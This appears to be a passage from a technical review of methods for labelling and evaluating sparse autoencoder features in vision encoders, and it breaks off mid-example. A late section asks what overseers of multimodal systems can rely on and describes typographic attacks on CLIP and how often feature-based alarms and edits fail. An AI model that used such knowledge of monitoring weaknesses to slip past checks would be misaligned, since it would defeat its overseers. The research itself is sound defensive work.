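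Automatic judges may be unreliable. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), DreamSim was right on 50.5% of odd-one-out trials and LPIPS on 46.2%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Two general-purpose models did better, GPT-5.4 (57.6%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.0%), and a model trained for the task reached 65.0%. These trials may be harder than picking which of three images doesn't belong with a feature's top images. But DreamSim gives each pair of images a single similarity score, whereas people's judgments of a pair change with the third image.

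### Describing a feature and predicting its activations

The autointerpretability score also tests a description of the feature. It comes from research on language models. One model describes a feature from examples, and the same model or another one uses the description to predict the feature's activations on new text. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted this method to images by turning the images into text:

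1. They divided each image into a grid of 4 × 4 squares. LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model from 2023, described the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
2. For each feature, they found the ten images with the highest average activation and expressed its activation in each square as a whole number from 0 to 10.
3. They gave Gemma, a language model, the captions and activations for five of these images and asked it to name the visual concept that causes high activation.
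4. They gave Gemma this description together with the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and asked it to predict the activation in each of the 160 squares.
5. They correlated the predictions with the true activations.

Gemma received no images. Chiaburu and colleagues applied the procedure to the 200 features with the highest average activation in each of 27 dictionaries, each containing 12,288 features. The dictionaries covered three encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT), three types of SAE and three image collections.

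| SAE type | Features active per patch | Variance recovered | Average autointerpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | about 6,100 | 93–99% | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK | about 2,500 | 90–99% | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | about 100 | 89–99% | 0.28 to 0.43 |

(A matching-pursuit SAE picks one feature at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what is still unexplained.)

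The low scores are limited evidence about SAEs in general because these SAEs are unusual. The TopK SAEs used about 2,500 features for every patch, while those in Colin and colleagues' comparison of six transformers used at most 38. With so many features active at once, training puts little pressure on any of them to represent a single thing. The 200 features with the highest average activation may also be more generic than the rest of the dictionary.

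### What the shuffled captions rule out

As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues randomly shuffled the captions among the squares. For one ReLU SAE on DINOv2, the score fell from 0.35 to −0.01. The predictions therefore depend on the content of each square's caption.

On the same bird photographs, DINOv2's own neurons scored 0.28, not far below the SAE's 0.35. The study also doesn't include an untrained SAE, so the control doesn't show that training the SAE contributed anything.

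Some of the dictionaries may have been close to untrained. Chiaburu and colleagues report the highest cosine similarity between any two directions in each dictionary. For ReLU SAEs, it is 0.2111 in all six cases with ViT and SigLIP, and 0.3146 in all three with DINOv2. Dictionaries learned from different encoders and images should not agree to four decimal places. The values are also close to what 12,288 random directions would give (about 0.21 and 0.29, respectively). Perhaps training mainly changed the encoder half of these SAEs and left the directions near a shared random starting point. If so, nearly random dictionaries scored higher than most of the TopK dictionaries.

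The score also depends on the language model. For the same SAE, it ranged from 0.20 with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to 0.35 with a 12-billion-parameter one. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* points out that this kind of test makes it hard to separate the quality of the description from the interpretability of the feature.

### A "green vegetation" feature that responds to sky

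Chiaburu and colleagues give a detailed example in which Gemma described a feature as responding to green vegetation, especially leaves, grass and plants. But the examples Gemma had received included a patch of blue sky with clouds, which activated the feature more strongly (6) than a patch of grass did (5). A bird's wing had an activation of 3. The description still had a correlation of 0.76 on the new images, far above average.

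This is labeler projection by a program. Gemma picked the most obvious common theme and left out a patch that didn't fit, and the resulting label scored well. The feature may respond to outdoor backgrounds in general, which are usually green in bird photographs.

Correlation misses other errors too. It ignores the overall level of the predictions, so Gemma was not penalized for predicting 9 for squares where the true value was 5. EleutherAI, a research group that works on language models, notes that descriptions that are too broad can still score well. Suppose a feature is fully active on 20 squares with oak leaves and inactive on the other 140, 20 of which show different plants. Someone who predicts full activation for all plants is wrong about half of the squares they pick, but the correlation is still 0.65.

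### Do the scores agree with one another?

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared the autointerpretability score with six other measures, including the monosemanticity score, the variance recovered and the share of features that are active. Across the 27 dictionaries, only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, positive or negative, and none of the three involved the autointerpretability score or the monosemanticity score. Two of the three went against the linear representation hypothesis. For example, dictionaries with fewer active features tended to contain more directions that were nearly identical, whereas under the hypothesis a dictionary should have both few active features and nearly orthogonal directions.

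They conclude that no single measure of this kind is enough to verify that an SAE is interpretable. This is reasonable, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the 27 dictionaries come from only three types of SAE. These types differ enormously in how many features are active, so the correlations mostly reflect differences between the types.

The result for the monosemanticity score has a more specific problem. Chiaburu and colleagues used the formula that divides by the number of pairs, which gives low scores to features that are rarely active. Their scores followed exactly this pattern:

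| SAE type | Share of features active | Monosemanticity score, divided by number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 50% | 0.0033 to 0.1060 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.0023 to 0.0580 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.0004 to 0.0152 |

They describe these values as extremely low and contrast them with the 0.1 to 0.6 in Pach and colleagues' work, but the two sets come from different formulas. Across their published averages, this version of the score has a correlation of −0.33 with the autointerpretability score. That doesn't tell us whether the weighted average would agree with the autointerpretability score, which nobody seems to have tested.

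### Two features and sixteen people

Chiaburu and colleagues checked the autointerpretability score against human judgment by giving people the same task. Participants saw five images with a feature's activations marked on the squares, described the feature, and then predicted its activations on ten more images. They used a scale from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 10. Of 21 participants, 16 gave usable descriptions. The task took 25 minutes on average and covered only two features, "branches" and "water".

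For each image, Chiaburu and colleagues measured how well Gemma and the participants had predicted the activations. They excluded six of the 20 images because the feature was inactive everywhere on them, so no correlation could be computed. Over the remaining 14, the two sets of results correlated at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true relation could be anything from very weak to very strong.

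To replace human judges, the score would have to rank features as people do. Even a precise estimate of the correlation wouldn't test this, because each data point is an image. The correlation shows that images on which people predicted poorly also tended to be difficult for Gemma. Two features allow only one comparison between features. Gemma and the participants both did better on "water" than on "branches", but they would agree on a single comparison half the time by chance. Most people also found the descriptions of both features easily, so the study doesn't cover features that people find confusing.

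Gemma predicted activations better than the participants did, scoring 0.66 against their 0.51 for "branches" and 0.88 against their 0.63 for "water". Chiaburu and colleagues take this as support for the method. But if a program can predict activations that people can't, a high score from the program is weaker evidence that people understand the feature.

### When the judge is another model

All of these scores use one trained model to evaluate another. If the two learned similar things from similar data, they can make the same errors. Suppose a feature responds to both lizards and leaves. A person would see two unrelated categories, but an evaluating model that places lizards near plants, as the supervised ViT-B did before AligNet training, would give the images a high similarity and the feature a high monosemanticity score.

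Researchers try to avoid this circularity by using a different encoder to score the features. Pach and colleagues mostly used DINOv2 to score features from CLIP, and Chiaburu and colleagues never used an encoder to score its own features. This removes the most direct circularity, but not errors that many encoders share. Such errors can't be very widespread for the neurons that Zimmermann and colleagues tested, because the program's scores came so close to the limit set by noise in the human data. There is no comparable evidence for SAE features in current transformers.

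A judge can also miss something that people see easily. For example, the top images of a motion-blur feature might show a car, a dog and a dancer, which a judge that mainly compares objects would rate as dissimilar. Captions lose information too. If LLaVA describes the dog's brown fur but not the blur, Gemma can't find the pattern. The captioner also sees only one square at a time, while the encoder's vector for a patch depends on the whole image. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that captions discard visual information and that a low score may not reflect a flaw in the feature. They suggest giving the images directly to a newer vision-language model, which would avoid the captions but not the possibility of shared errors.

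The risk increases if researchers start training models to score well. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that this could produce models with excellent scores that people still can't understand. This could happen unintentionally with the version of DINOv2 trained on the NIGHTS judgments. DreamSim was trained on the same judgments, so it may give that version's features high coherence scores simply because the two models now measure similarity in the same way. In that case, participants' clicks in the pointing task are better evidence than any score based on DreamSim.

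## Is the meaning in the feature or supplied by the labeler?

Suppose a feature's top images all show water, and a labeler names it "water". The encoder may have learned to represent water, but the dictionary method or the labeler could make the feature look just as meaningful even if it hasn't. Dictionary methods are designed to find directions that few images activate. Images far along the same direction often look alike, so these methods could produce groups of similar images from almost any encoder. The labeler already knows the concept of water, and will tend to find it in any set of images that contains some.

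Researchers can test whether a feature's apparent meaning comes from the encoder's training, the dictionary, or the labeler by changing one and keeping the others fixed. If features look equally meaningful when the encoder has random weights, the meaning did not come from the encoder's training. If a second dictionary for the same encoder lacks the feature, the meaning depends partly on the dictionary. If the label fails to predict which new images activate the feature, at least part of the meaning came from the labeler.

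### What the top images leave out

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They set each neuron of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The averages were:

| Images, ranked by activation | Share of the neuron's total effect |
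|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top half | 77% |

A labeler who sees only a neuron's top 100 images misses more than 98% of what the neuron does, even though each of those images matters about eight times as much as an average image. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing but also responds, more weakly, to dogs and similar animals, so anyone who looked only at its top images would call it "snow".

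These figures are for ordinary neurons. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most images, so its effect probably comes from fewer of them. But weak activations can contradict an SAE feature's label too, as with the "green vegetation" feature that also responded to sky.

The images that activate a feature most strongly can even be the least typical ones. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, found that an SAE feature for weakly stained tissue could respond most strongly to empty microscope slides. They had GPT-4.1 write labels from images in different parts of the activation range. To test each label, they gave it to GPT-4.1 with a set of new images, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to pick out the images that showed the concept. Random guessing would score an F1 of about 50.

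On tissue images, labels written from the most extreme images scored 63.6, while labels from the upper 60% of the active images scored 69.9. On satellite images, labels from the extremes scored 65.0 and labels from the upper half scored 71.2. Computer-generated faces, which have few outliers, showed the opposite pattern, with labels from the top fifth scoring 65.0 and labels from nearly the whole range scoring 59.3.

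Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is to describe a neuron by several weighted concepts, fitted to its activations on all images. The predicted activation for an image $x$ is

$$s(x) = \sum_c w_c\, P(c \mid x)$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c$ appears in the image. If "snow" has a weight of 0.9 and "dog" a weight of 0.4, the prediction is 0.9 for a ski slope, 0.4 for a dog on grass and 1.3 for a dog in snow. A labeler can then be wrong about the dogs in a way that the data will reveal.

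### Why agreement between labelers is not accuracy

Labelers can agree perfectly and all be wrong, as the background-blur feature shows. Asking more people wouldn't help, because they would see the same photographs and also tend to name the main object. Agreement shows that people interpret the pictures the same way, but it doesn't test their interpretation against the feature. Confidence is also unreliable, since people were most confident about DINOv2's features but described them least consistently.

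Programs can also make the same mistake about a feature, so Oikarinen and Weng recommend that one model write the labels and another test them. Meissen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for both, but they also had Qwen3-VL write labels for the face features. When both models were given randomly chosen inactive images for comparison, GPT-4.1 scored Qwen's labels 66.9 and its own 65.9. It therefore didn't favour its own labels, although the two models may still misread some features in the same way.

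### Showing the labeler what doesn't activate the feature

A picture of a spider without a web can help settle whether a feature responds to spiders or to their webs, while adding more labelers can't. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) search for such pictures automatically. For each of the feature's top-activating images, they use CLIP to find the most similar image among those that activate the feature less than average. They then give a vision-language model nine top-activating images and nine of these contrastive ones, and it describes what only the top-activating images have.

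In one test, a model wrote three labels for each of 200 features from an SAE trained on CLIP. The 600 labels included 529 distinct ones when the model saw contrastive images as well as active ones, compared with 390 when it saw only active images. For one feature, the active images showed women in various settings and the contrastive images mostly showed men. Adding the contrastive images changed the labels from descriptions of what the people were doing to descriptions of women.

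Labels can be more varied without being more accurate, so Bouanani and colleagues also checked how well each label predicted the feature's activations on real images. They used SigLIP to score how well the label fitted each image, then correlated those scores with the activations. The correlation improved significantly for all but one of the labeling models they tried, by up to about 18%.

They also use the contrastive images to choose between candidate labels. Let $p$ be CLIP's vector for an active image and $c$ its vector for the matching contrastive image, both of length 1. They remove some of what the two share:

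$$v = p - \gamma\,(p \cdot c)\,c$$

For example, suppose CLIP's vectors had one entry for webs and one for spiders. A photograph of a spider in its web activates the feature and has the vector $p$ = (0.6, 0.8). A photograph of a spider on a leaf has the vector $c$ = (0, 1). At first, the label "spider" scores 0.8 and "web" scores 0.6. With $\gamma = 1$, the subtraction leaves $v$ = (0.6, 0), so "web" scores 0.6 and "spider" scores 0. This happened with a real feature that other methods had named "spider" or "garden spider". The image that activated it fifth most strongly showed a web with no spider.

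To test the labels, Bouanani and colleagues generated images from them and measured how strongly the images activated the feature, as a percentage of its maximum. For a TopK SAE on CLIP, labels from an existing method that doesn't use contrastive images reached 50%. The subtraction raised this to 57%, and adding candidate labels written from contrastive images raised it to 62%. For an SAE with a sparsity penalty, the same three methods reached 29%, 35% and 35%.

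Contrastive images helped much less with the full range of activations. Averaged over all the networks and SAEs, the correlation between labels and activations rose only from 0.23 to 0.26. Oikarinen and Weng's weighted concepts reached 0.28, which makes sense because their method fits the whole range.

The subtraction can also remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the contrastive images showed other animals in the same habitat. Subtracting them removed most of the animal content, and the best remaining label was "elephant tree", which is a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the label was "African elephant".

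### Generating the missing picture

In a collection where every animal stands in front of a blurred background, and nothing else does, no contrastive photograph exists. Someone has to make one. Meissen and colleagues take an image's vector, move it up or down along the feature's direction, and use an image generator to turn both results into pictures. Ideally, the two pictures differ only in what the feature represents. They compared these counterfactual images with other kinds of inactive image. The scores are F1:

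| Inactive images shown to the labeler | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Similar real images (better of two methods) | 59.7 | 59.0 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Counterfactuals were best only for faces, and only when GPT-4.1 wrote the labels. A generator can remove glasses from a face, but it's unclear what should replace the water in a satellite image of open water. Random inactive images take no effort to produce and improved the labels in every column.

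Similar real images usually made labels worse, which conflicts with Bouanani and colleagues' results. Meissen and colleagues think real images differing in only one concept are rare. But the two groups also chose similar images and scored labels in different ways, so the cause of the conflict is unclear.

Another of their tests suggests that the labeler is not always the problem. They trained classifiers to find directions for known face attributes and treated these directions as features. The attributes' true names scored 88.2, and GPT-4.1's labels scored 85.2 with random inactive images and 87.5 with counterfactuals. So when a direction stands for one familiar attribute, GPT-4.1's labels score almost as high as the true names. Its labels score much lower on SAE features, which suggests that many of those features don't stand for any single thing GPT-4.1 can name.

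### Readable features from networks that learned nothing

The dictionary method might produce readable features even if the encoder has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomly weighted versions of the same models. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in new text were the ones that activate it.

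In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, though the gap was wider in small models. Features from random models tended to respond to one word or a few and, unlike features from trained models, didn't become more abstract in later layers. A feature for a single word is easy to describe, so it gets a good score.

An SAE may find fewer recognisable features in an untrained vision encoder than in an untrained language model. In an untrained language model, every occurrence of a word starts out as the same vector, so a feature can match that word without the model having learned anything. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance. Image patches rarely repeat exactly, but an untrained vision encoder would still give similar vectors to similar colours and textures, which may be why people could recognise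 patterns in the units of untrained vision networks.

### Nearly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. The resulting SAEs scored nearly as well on interpretability as normal ones (0.87 against 0.90). Partly for this reason, the researchers conclude that current scores can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

One reason the result is weaker than it sounds is that each direction in the dictionary only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction at that limit is 0.8 times the old direction plus 0.6 times a new one at right angles to it (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so its cosine similarity with the new direction is 0.6. Two unrelated directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the limit still allows substantial learning.

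Second, these directions affect how the SAE reconstructs a vector, but its encoder determines when each feature is active. The interpretability score depends only on when a feature is active, and in this version the encoder was trained without restrictions.

Fixing the encoder at random weights is a harder test, because training can then adjust only each feature's threshold and its direction in the dictionary. About 30% of these features scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5 and normal SAEs averaged 0.90. This is good evidence that training an SAE makes its features more readable, but it also means that a labeler can find plausible names for some features in a dictionary that has learned little.

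Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs find the right features in data whose true features are known. They made artificial vectors by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions much more common than others. All four types of SAE recovered 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the directions, and TopK found 43%. The directions the SAEs found were almost all common ones. If real dictionaries behave like this, the lack of a feature for a rare category is weak evidence that the encoder doesn't represent that category.

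Both studies are mainly about language models. In the only vision test, which was small, Korznikov and colleagues compared features from trained and random SAEs on four layers of CLIP, using images from several points of each feature's range, including the median. In two layers, some trained features were clearer than the random ones, but in the other two, many trained features were ambiguous. The researchers gave no scores. For vision, the best evidence that training an SAE matters is still the comparison with annotated attributes, where untrained SAEs scored close to zero on edited pictures.

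### Dictionaries that change from run to run

If a feature describes something in the encoder, training a second SAE on the same encoder should find it again. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tested this by changing only the random seed. They paired the directions of two dictionaries one-to-one in the best possible way and averaged the cosine similarities:

$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos\bigl(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\bigr)$$

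Here $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are directions in the two dictionaries, $m$ is the number of directions in each, and $\pi$ is a way of pairing them. On DINOv2, TopK SAEs scored 0.54 and SAEs with a sparsity penalty scored 0.71. In one example, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in the next run; its best match had a similarity of 0.58.

Fel and colleagues suggest that about half of the features survive from one run to the next. A score of 0.54 is consistent with that, but also with every feature shifting by about 57 degrees. Other researchers counted close matches instead and found them for 84% of DINOv2's features, so the share that survives depends heavily on the SAE and on what counts as the same feature.

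Their remedy is to tie the dictionary to real data. They group the encoder's vectors into 32,000 clusters and take the centre of each. Every direction in the dictionary must then be a weighted average of these centres, plus a small correction:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The rows of $C$ are the cluster centres. The weights in each row of $W$ are non-negative and add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ is the correction, which can't exceed a fixed length. If the cluster centres have no negative entries, no weighted average of them can point in the direction (0.8, −0.6), which an ordinary SAE could use.

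On DINOv2, this raised stability from 0.54 to 0.93, while the variance recovered stayed almost the same (89.3% against 89.5%). The directions were also much closer to real data. In a supervised ViT, with the largest dictionaries, they matched the classifier's class directions better than those of an ordinary TopK SAE did (0.50 against 0.29).

Some of the stability may come from the starting point. In the code that Fel and colleagues print, each direction starts as one of the cluster centres, in a fixed order. Runs that share the same centres begin with identical dictionaries, while ordinary SAEs begin with different random ones. Stability also doesn't necessarily mean that a dictionary is meaningful, since two runs that started with the same random directions and kept them unchanged would have a perfect stability score of 1.

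### Concepts that recur without a labeler

The best argument that labelers don't supply all of a feature's meaning comes from comparing networks with one another and with brains. Nobody has to name the features to make this comparison, so a labeler can't influence the result.

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with different designs and training tasks. They called a dimension universal if they could predict it well from the dimensions of other networks. The most universal dimensions were also the most predictable from brain scans of people looking at pictures. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

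Mahner and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 162 models. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting human odd-one-out choices and the activity of neurons in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Universality correlated with predictive performance at 0.76 for the human choices and 0.74 for the neurons. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks scored close to zero on universality, so the agreement doesn't come simply from factorising similarities between the same photographs.

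Networks may share more features than comparing their neurons suggests. Suppose one network has a neuron for a single feature, and another has a neuron that mixes this feature equally with two others. If the features are independent, the two neurons correlate at only $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, even if both networks represent all three features. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) replaced neurons with SAE features and found closer matches between the deep layers of ImageNet networks trained from different random starts. Using SAE features also improved predictions of human brain activity.

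Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, report that different models' SAE features often agree better than the original vectors do, even between image and text models. But they compared similarities between items, not individual features, so two models could agree without having any matching features. They also note that researchers haven't agreed on what models converge toward.

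The evidence is much better for a few broad dimensions than for thousands of specific features. If fewer than ten dimensions account for most of a network's similarity to the brain, that similarity can't confirm a feature for striped bellies. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features directly with voxels, the small volumes that a brain scan measures. The highest similarity was 0.76, but the average was about 0.24, or roughly 6% of the variance. Noise in brain scans limits how high the similarity can go.

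Saying what the shared dimensions mean also requires a labeler. Mao and colleagues found that the features most similar to a face-selective brain region respond to faces, but they inferred this from the features' top five images.

### Where the shared concepts could come from

Vision networks learn from photographs that people took, selected and often captioned. Different networks might therefore learn the same features because their training photographs reflect the same human habits. For example, if photographers everywhere blur the background behind animals, every network could learn a feature that responds to the blur. That feature would also correlate with a brain region that responds to animals, as long as animals in the test pictures also had blurred backgrounds, but labelers would still be wrong to call it "animal".

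Captions can't fully explain the universal dimensions. Among networks trained on the same images, those trained without captions were at least as universal as those trained with them, although the difference was not significant. Macaques can't read, yet their neurons also favour the universal dimensions. The dimensions are therefore unlikely to merely reflect how people use words, but these results don't show that they match human categories.

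The choice of photographs has more support as an explanation. Mahner and colleagues compared four networks that differed only in their training images. The one trained only on faces had an average universality of 0.056, while those trained on varied objects had 0.102 to 0.106. The training task also seems to matter. Among 25 networks with the same design and images, those trained to classify objects had the most universal dimensions, and those trained to remove noise from images had the least universal ones. Training models on human similarity judgments also raised universality in eight of nine cases.

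The measure favours this outcome because a dimension counts as universal if it recurs in the other models in the collection. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection leans toward tasks people find useful and that their images show everyday objects. Still, the ranking of models was similar (a correlation of 0.81) when they used ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects in cluttered scenes and from unusual angles. So the dimensions don't depend on tidy, centred test photographs, though most of the models learned from pictures of that kind.

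A stronger test would be to train networks on images that nobody framed, such as continuous video from a camera on a robot or an animal. If the same dimensions appeared, photographers' habits could not explain them.

### A test that could tell the sources apart

The methods above each control for one source of error, and a single experiment could combine them:

1. **Choose features at random** from the dictionary, so that easily named ones aren't overrepresented.
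2. **Fix the labels in advance.** Labelers see active and inactive images, write a label, and can't change it later.
3. **Collect new images from the full activation range**, including many that don't activate the feature at all.
4. **Add near misses**, which separate the label from whatever usually accompanies it.
5. **Ask other people to predict.** One group sees only the label and never the feature's images. Another sees the images but not the label. Both say which new images will activate the feature.
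6. **Repeat everything with controls**: an SAE trained on an encoder with random weights, an SAE whose own encoder weights stay random, a second SAE trained from a different start, and labels swapped between features.

Inactive images need to make up the same share of the results as they do of the full collection. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 images, and its label fits all 100 but also 2% of the rest. In a test with equal numbers of active and inactive images, 98% of the images that fit the label activate the feature. In the full collection, the label also fits 198 inactive images, so only 34% of the images that fit it activate the feature.

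Near misses would expose the background-blur feature immediately:

| New image | "Animal" predicts | The feature is |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard, blurred background | Active | Active |
| Dog in a sharp street scene | Active | Inactive |
| Coffee cup, blurred background | Inactive | Active |
| Sharp street scene, no animal | Inactive | Inactive |

The label "animal" was always right on the original collection, but with equal numbers of each, it is right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

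The possible results would point to different sources:

| Result | Likely source of the meaning |
|---|---|
| The label predicts near misses and weak activations, features from the random controls do much worse, and the second SAE has a matching feature | The encoder |
| Labels work equally well for features from an encoder with random weights | Similarities already present in the images |
| Labels work equally well when the SAE's own encoder weights are random | The trained encoder, with little contribution from training the SAE |
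| The label predicts well, but the second SAE has no matching feature | The encoder's information, divided up in a way that depends on the dictionary |
| The label works for top images but does no better than a swapped label on near misses | The labeler |

Comparing the two groups of predictors helps explain why a label fails. If people who saw the feature's images can predict the near misses and people who saw only the label can't, the feature has a pattern people recognise, but the labeler described it badly. If neither group can, the feature may still play a consistent role in the model, but there is no evidence that it matches a human category.

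## What can those who oversee multimodal systems rely on?

Many systems pass a vision encoder's output to a language model or a robot controller, and someone has to check what the whole system does. Named features could help this overseer in four ways. The overseer can audit an encoder for cues it shouldn't use, raise an alarm when a feature fires, explain a decision by the features behind it, or change the system's behaviour by editing a feature. These uses need different kinds of match between a feature and its name:

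| Use | Match it needs | Result if the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing for unwanted cues | Same items and causal role | The overseer blames or clears the wrong cue |
| Raising an alarm | Same items | False alarms and missed images |
| Explaining a decision | Same items and causal role | The explanation names something the system didn't use |
| Editing behaviour | Causal role, limited to the named concept | The edit does nothing or changes other things too |

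An alarm with a high threshold will miss unusual members of a category if the feature responds to them more weakly, so in that case it matters whether the feature's responses follow people's order of typicality. Whether features match human similarity judgments matters mainly when an overseer uses them to search for images like one that caused trouble.

### Auditing for unwanted cues

Writing "tiger" on a photograph of something else can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. This is called a typographic attack. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, looked for SAE features that respond to writing in images and suppressed them. They also suppressed features for hair colour, which interfered with classifying gender in a collection of celebrity faces, and for land and water backgrounds in a collection of bird pictures. Classification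 improved in all three cases, and the method beat the best existing defence against typographic attacks.

This is good evidence that the suppressed features carried something harmful to the task, but weaker evidence that their names are exactly right. If the "water background" feature also responded to beaches, suppressing it could help just as much.

An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because a dictionary can lack a feature for a cue that the encoder uses. Klotz and colleagues found that supervised probes recovered bird attributes much better than SAE features did. An overseer who suspects a particular cue and has labelled examples of it should therefore train a probe. A dictionary is more useful for finding cues that nobody thought to list.

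### Editing a feature and watching the output

When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a CLIP feature they had named "blue feathers" in a picture of a blue jay, a bird classifier changed its answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. They also suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2 while a second program labelled each part of a beach scene. The labels for the sandy areas changed to "earth, ground" or "water", and the labels elsewhere hardly changed.

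Both results fit the features' names. But the researchers found these features by hand and reported examples instead of success rates, so we don't know how often such edits work.

Pach and colleagues measured this for 100 features in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They used LLaVA, which passes CLIP's patch vectors to a language model that answers in text. They placed an SAE between CLIP and the language model and set one feature to a chosen value on every patch, without changing the language model. As they turned up a "pencil" feature, the model eventually answered a request for a love poem with a poem about pencils.

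The insertion test raised a feature while LLaVA answered ten unrelated requests, such as inventing a new holiday. The suppression test lowered a feature while LLaVA described images. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results. The comparison method was difference in means, a standard method that steers along the difference between average activations with and without a concept.

| | SAE feature | Difference in means |
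|---|---|---|
| **Insertion:** concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Request still followed | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| **Suppression:** concept removed | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated content kept | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The SAE features were no better at inserting or removing a concept, but they did much less damage to everything else. Still, almost half of the suppressions failed on at least one count. That failure rate is too high for filtering out harmful content before it reaches the language model, which is one use that Pach and colleagues suggest.

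In another test, LLaVA had to name a blank white image in one word, and CLIP measured the similarity between that word and the feature's top-activating images. Raising the feature's activation increased the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names score 0.185 and correct pairs score 0.283, so this moved the answers from about a quarter of the way up that range to about three quarters.

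Changing a feature often had broader effects than its name implied. A "golden retriever" feature could make LLaVA mention any kind of dog, perhaps because the language model doesn't distinguish breeds as finely as the encoder does. Lowering a "knife" feature first made LLaVA call the knives wooden utensils, and lowering it further removed them from the description. Some features that detected a concept had no clear effect.

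Joseph and colleagues estimated how common such features are in CLIP. They set a feature to a very high value on every patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities for about 5,000 words changed. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes. It is about 1 if all the probability moves to one word, and about $1/n$ if it spreads evenly over $n$ words. Of 12,000 features in a late layer, 1,322 scored above 0.10, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word.

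So an overseer could steer only about 11% of these features by this standard, which is lenient. A feature that raised nine unrelated words equally would score 0.11 and pass. The score also doesn't check whether the words match the images that activate the feature. A similar share of neurons was steerable, but the SAE had many more features than CLIP had neurons, so it gave access to about 550 words in one sample, compared with 50 for neurons.

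Inserting an SAE can also change behaviour before anyone edits a feature. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) observed this in π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained an SAE on activations averaged over the 50 positions that the model uses to plan movements. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction cut the robot's success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the SAE recovered more than 95% of the activations' variance. Stevens and colleagues reduce this risk by adding back what the SAE failed to reconstruct. Either way, a fair test compares the edited run with one in which the SAE is present but no feature is edited.

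### Explaining a decision

Suppose a robot reaches for a can of soup while a feature named "soup can" is active. If the can stood in the same place in all the training demonstrations, the feature could represent that place just as well as the can. Increasing the feature's activation would send the arm there in either case, so an overseer couldn't conclude from a successful edit that the robot reached because it recognised the can.

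Grant and colleagues argue that this problem affects every feature learned from such demonstrations. They therefore recorded a model's activations during one task and copied them into the same model during a different task in a new scene. If the activations represented the goal of picking up an object, the robot should have looked for the object in the new scene. Instead, π0.5 repeated the movement from the first task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In a test with a real robot arm, they moved the original block 10–15 cm away. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the block's old position and picked up the wrong block if one was there, or otherwise closed on nothing.

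This experiment suggests a simple check for anyone who wants to explain a robot's behaviour by an object feature, which is to move the object and see whether the feature and the robot follow it. The results don't show that every object feature is really a location feature. The researchers copied whole layers close to the model's output, which may determine the movement regardless of what earlier features represent, and two other models repeated the old movement much less often (52.1% and 57.0%).

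### When most alarms are false

An alarm doesn't need a causal feature. It needs one that fires on the right images and rarely on others, and "rarely" is a demanding standard if the targets are uncommon. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of target images and 2% of others, and one image in 1,000 is a target. Among a million images:
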